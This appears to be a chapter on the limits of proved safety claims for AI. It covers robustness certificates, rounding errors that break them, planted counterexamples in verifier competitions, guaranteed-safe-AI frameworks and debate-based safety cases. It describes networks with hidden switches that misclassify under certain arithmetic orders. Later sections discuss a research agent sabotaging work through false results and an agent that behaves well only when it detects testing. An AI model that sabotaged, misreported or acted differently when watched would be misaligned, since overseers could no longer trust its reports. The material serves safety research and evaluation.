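The charge that disclaimers excuse poor work came up in the libcrux dispute, when Symbolic Software (2026) complained that Bhargavan's post on the limits of verification left out known bugs. A disclaimer such as "we have not verified the surrounding code" alerts readers to possible undiscovered bugs, but it does not replace reporting known ones. Those need their own list, with the affected versions and what users should do.

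An assumption that fails where the customer uses the product is a limitation for that customer, however clearly the developer has stated it. The seL4 Foundation writes that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because a short list of them leaves people with much less to check than thousands of lines of code. The list does reduce the checking, but the customer should still work out before buying how much of the intended use the statement covers. If the aisles are wet or open to people on four shifts out of five, the robot's proof covers at most one shift in five, and the customer should judge the rest by the test results alone.

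## Claims of proved safety for AI systems

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying, adding and applying simple functions, using numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Nobody can write a formal specification for most of what people want from a network, such as recognising a pedestrian. Researchers who want to prove something about a network therefore start from a property they can state exactly.

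### What a robustness certificate covers

The usual choice is *local robustness*. A classifier is a network that gives each class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. It is locally robust at an input *x* within distance ε if

for every input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

A *certificate* is a verification program's claim to have proved this for one network, one *x* and one ε.

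Some verifiers follow the whole range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies a cheaper method. The margin *m*(*x*) is the gap between the winning score and the score of another class. From the network's weights, one can compute a number *L* such that the margin never changes by more than *L* times the distance between two inputs. Anywhere within ε of *x*, the margin is therefore at least *m*(*x*) − *L*ε, so the winner stays ahead of that class if

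m(x) > Lε.

If the margin is 2, *L* is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the class can't change. The certifier repeats this check for each of the other classes.

The theorem covers less than the word "robust" suggests. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1. For MNIST, Murray uses ε = 0.3, measured as straight-line distance. This allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 to change by about 0.01 each. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, which exceeds the limit. A person would hardly notice if the digit moved one pixel to the left, but this changes many pixels, so the certificate will rarely cover it.

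A certificate also covers only one input and those close to it. A camera will practically never take the same picture twice, so certificates for a test set only indicate how often the method would succeed on new pictures. Getting the guarantee for a new picture requires running the certifier on it, which takes a few milliseconds with Murray's certifier.

The definition of local robustness doesn't require the network's answer to be correct, so a network that always answers "7" is locally robust everywhere. In Murray's figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the check above certifies about 46 per cent of the test photographs, but only 36 per cent are both certified and correctly classified. For roughly one photograph in ten, the certificate therefore guarantees that small changes won't correct the network's wrong answer.

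The claim is easy to falsify, because one image within ε that the deployed network puts in a different class is enough.

### Certificates that rounding breaks

Most verifiers prove their theorem about a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network rounds its results, typically to 32-bit numbers with about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic because 2²⁴ + 1 cannot be stored. Rounding can also break a proved property. The function *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which some networks use, never decreases as *x* grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit result falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when *x* rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

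Murray asked whether rounding could defeat a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. The certifier computes in exact fractions, so it does no rounding itself. It also overestimates how far the margin can fall, which might have left enough slack to cover the network's rounding.

Murray collected 30 false certificates for each of three networks, though only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. A search among ordinary images at the standard distances found none. Murray then altered the networks. In the one for MNIST, he added a million to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect. With real numbers, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are one sixteenth apart, so adding a million causes large rounding errors that remain after the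 subtraction.

| Altered network | False certificates found at the standard distance | Share of all its certificates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. The search could have missed cases, so these counts are lower bounds. They matter most to someone who receives a network and its certificates from a supplier they have no reason to trust.

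The order of additions can matter as much as their precision. Szász and colleagues hid a switch in an MNIST network that makes it misclassify images when the computer adds certain numbers in a particular order. On one graphics processor, the network classified 98.11 per cent of images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11 per cent when the same software processed them one at a time. All ten verifier set-ups in the study caught this version, but none caught either of two others, one triggered by a change of precision and the other by a rare order of addition. The rare order did not occur in any of the eight environments tested, but a supplier who promises safety in every environment would still have to rule it out.

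Murray's repair adds a term to the check:

m(x) > Lε + E,

where *E* bounds how far rounding can shift the margin, at *x* and everywhere within ε of it. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that he had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard distances. The cost depends on the task. The share of test images both certified and correctly classified fell from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent on MNIST, but from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding in a more precise run brought the second figure back up to 27.52 per cent.

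He states the proof's limits. The proof checker Rocq checked the theory, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has verified. The theory assumes standard rounding and doesn't cover routines that particular chips implement differently.

One could instead verify the C code that implements a network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 examples with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11 per cent, wrong on 3 per cent and undecided on the rest, so roughly one in five of their definite answers was wrong.

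### Planted counterexamples

Verifiers have ordinary bugs as well. In a 2023 competition, a tool called Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set about vision transformers, a type of neural network for images. No other entrant could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test that doesn't depend on other tools. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while correctly classifying nearly everything around them. They kept the 206 chosen inputs that strong automated attacks failed to find. Any certificate for a region that contains one of these inputs is false.

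Marabou's 2023 version issued 29 such certificates. Two other leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each issued ten in one of its modes. Both used the same library, which treated every averaging layer as if its window moved by exactly the window's width. As with Lean's proof checkers, agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers fixed the bug, but the cause of Marabou's errors was still unknown when Zhou and colleagues wrote.

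The annual competition adopted the test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every instance had a counterexample, so a developer who knew this could tell that "proved" was always the wrong answer. The 2026 version mixed in instances that appear to be true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the 60 instances and α,β-CROWN gave one. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, lost this part to Vibecheck, which solved six fewer instances but made no mistakes.

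Across the whole main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer. Their counts range from one, for α,β-CROWN among 3,164 solved instances, to 955 for an early prototype. The counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false certificates. They may also miss some false certificates, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers and count a certificate as correct unless some tool produces a counterexample.

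They also had to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, the input has to meet the limits exactly. If the resulting outputs meet the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that found the input still earns points, but the result doesn't overturn another tool's certificate. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain, because the referee's run of the network also involves rounding.

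Their longer-term aim is to make verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check. This check would catch a bug like the one in the averaging layer if the checker didn't use the same faulty library, but it would still miss errors caused by rounding if the proofs were about real numbers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Local robustness is a property of a network near one input. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want theorems about what an AI system does to the world. Their framework has three parts:

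- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which other people can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI.

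The framework grades each part by how much assurance it gives. For world models, the lowest grade is having no model. Higher grades include uninspectable simulators learned from data, then models that experts have audited, and finally models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. Verification ranges from informal testing, through bounds on the probability of harm, to complete proofs. A high grade for one part doesn't make up for a low grade in another, because a complete proof that relies on an uninspectable simulator applies only to the simulator.

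Doubt about the world model limits a safety claim in the same way as doubt about a proof. If reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, they can't claim a risk much below 1 per cent without evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

Critics of the approach doubt that anyone will get that chance low enough for the threats that matter. They point to the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified the software with a tool called PropCheck, but the result covered errors in the program, not a short circuit, a faulty transistor or the landing itself.

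Safety is even harder to prove in biology. The critics argue that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state, and mapping about a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

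Defenders reply that this critique merges different proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) makes bolder claims than Dalrymple and colleagues did, and refuting the bolder claims does not refute the others. Defenders add that some of the proposed theorems are much narrower than "this sequence is harmless", such as a theorem that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

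The complaint is only partly fair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss bounding the risk that a given sequence has harmful applications. Much of the dispute comes down to which of these two theorems one has in mind:

| | The synthesiser never makes a listed sequence | A sequence's risk of harm is below a set bound |
|---|---|---|
| What the theorem is about | A program that compares orders with a list | A model of biology and of what people do with the product |
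| Main assumptions | Nobody can bypass the comparison, and the machine makes what the program tells it to make | The model includes every important route to harm |
| What would falsify the claim before any harm | A tester adds a harmless stand-in to the list and still obtains it | A laboratory result that the model had treated as almost impossible |
| What is left out | Pathogens that nobody listed, and pieces that someone joins elsewhere | Mechanisms that nobody has thought of |

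The critics' argument about simulating bodies is strong against the right-hand column but has little force against the left. However, the theorem in the left-hand column is only about a machine and a list, so calling it protection against engineered pandemics would be an exaggeration.

Similar theorems are possible for the ordinary software around an AI system, such as the hypervisor that separates programs on a shared computer. The main obstacle is the length of the code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the work grows with the square of that length. On that estimate, a program of 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years even if AI made the work ten times faster. The estimate is rough because it is based on a single project, seL4. A proof about the hypervisor would also not cover anything the AI system does through channels it is allowed to use,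 such as giving its users bad advice.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

For the most capable models, developers can't yet write a theorem that comes close to "this model is safe". Some researchers instead build a safety case in which a theorem supports one step. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) sketches such a case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results.

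The proposed remedy is to train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides who was more convincing, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one. Theorists have proved that, in certain idealised debates, an honest debater can win even when the judge could not have settled the question alone.

The argument depends on four claims. The first column of this table follows the sketch, and the others add the type of support each claim could have and what might refute it before anyone relies on the agent.

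| Claim | Possible support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Tests | A newly trained opponent regularly beats it |
| Being good at debate implies being mostly honest | Proof for idealised debates; tests of real judges | The judge prefers answers that the testers know to be false |
| The agent does not become much less honest in use | Continued training and spot checks | The rate of false answers in spot checks rises |
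| The setting tolerates some errors | Analysis of the setting; trials with planted errors | One planted false result gets through and would have done serious damage |

Only the second row contains anything to prove, and its theorem is not sufficient on its own. It assumes that training finds a nearly best strategy, but an agent could avoid trying some strategies and so never learn from them. The sketch therefore also requires guarantees about exploration during training, which nobody yet knows how to provide for real models. The theorem also makes an assumption about the judge, which human judges may not meet because they get tired and have blind spots.

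Buhl and colleagues call their argument a sketch and list the research problems that remain to be solved before it could be convincing. The sketch is a better model for a safety claim than many finished announcements because readers can see which premises are still missing.

The tests in the second row can catch a false answer only if testers know the true one, and more testing can't remove this limitation. But debate is meant for questions that people can't answer themselves. The theorem is supposed to extend the conclusion from questions people can answer to those they can't. If its assumptions fail only on hard questions, tests on easy ones will not reveal the failure.

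In September 2026 OpenAI proposed to require safety cases before training runs continue. This timing is sensible because a model can be dangerous to test or use inside a company before release. But a safety case for a partly trained model is about that version, and further training is meant to change it. Whoever writes the case would have to state in advance how much more training it covers and which result would stop the run.

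### What can fail before anyone is hurt

The assumptions behind a robustness certificate are the easiest of these to test in advance. An engineer can run the deployed network on the hardware customers will use and, without endangering anyone, search for an image that breaks the certificate. It is harder to test whether the changes that occur in service will be small changes to pixels, but engineers can collect images in fog, at night or through a dirty lens and measure how far they lie from the certified ones.

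A world model can also fail harmlessly if what it leaves out has small effects as well as large ones, because the small effects can warn its users. For example, a thermometer reading might differ from the temperature the model predicted. Some omissions give no such warning. A model of how people use an AI system might fit every small trial but fail once millions of people use the system and begin to react to one another. The mistake would be found only at that scale, when it might already have done damage.

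The worst case is an agent that behaves well whenever it can tell that it is being tested. If testers catch it behaving differently even once, they refute the assumption that it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A clean record gives that assumption little support, because an agent that recognises every test would produce the same record. The likelihood ratio, as used for the engine protocol, is close to 1, and more tests of the same type leave it there. It improves only if the testers make their tests harder to recognise or find evidence that doesn't depend on how the agent chooses to behave.

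Until such evidence is available, a developer can still limit what the agent can damage. The safety case should then make the narrower claim that an error in this setting would cause only tolerable damage. People can test much of that claim by planting errors.
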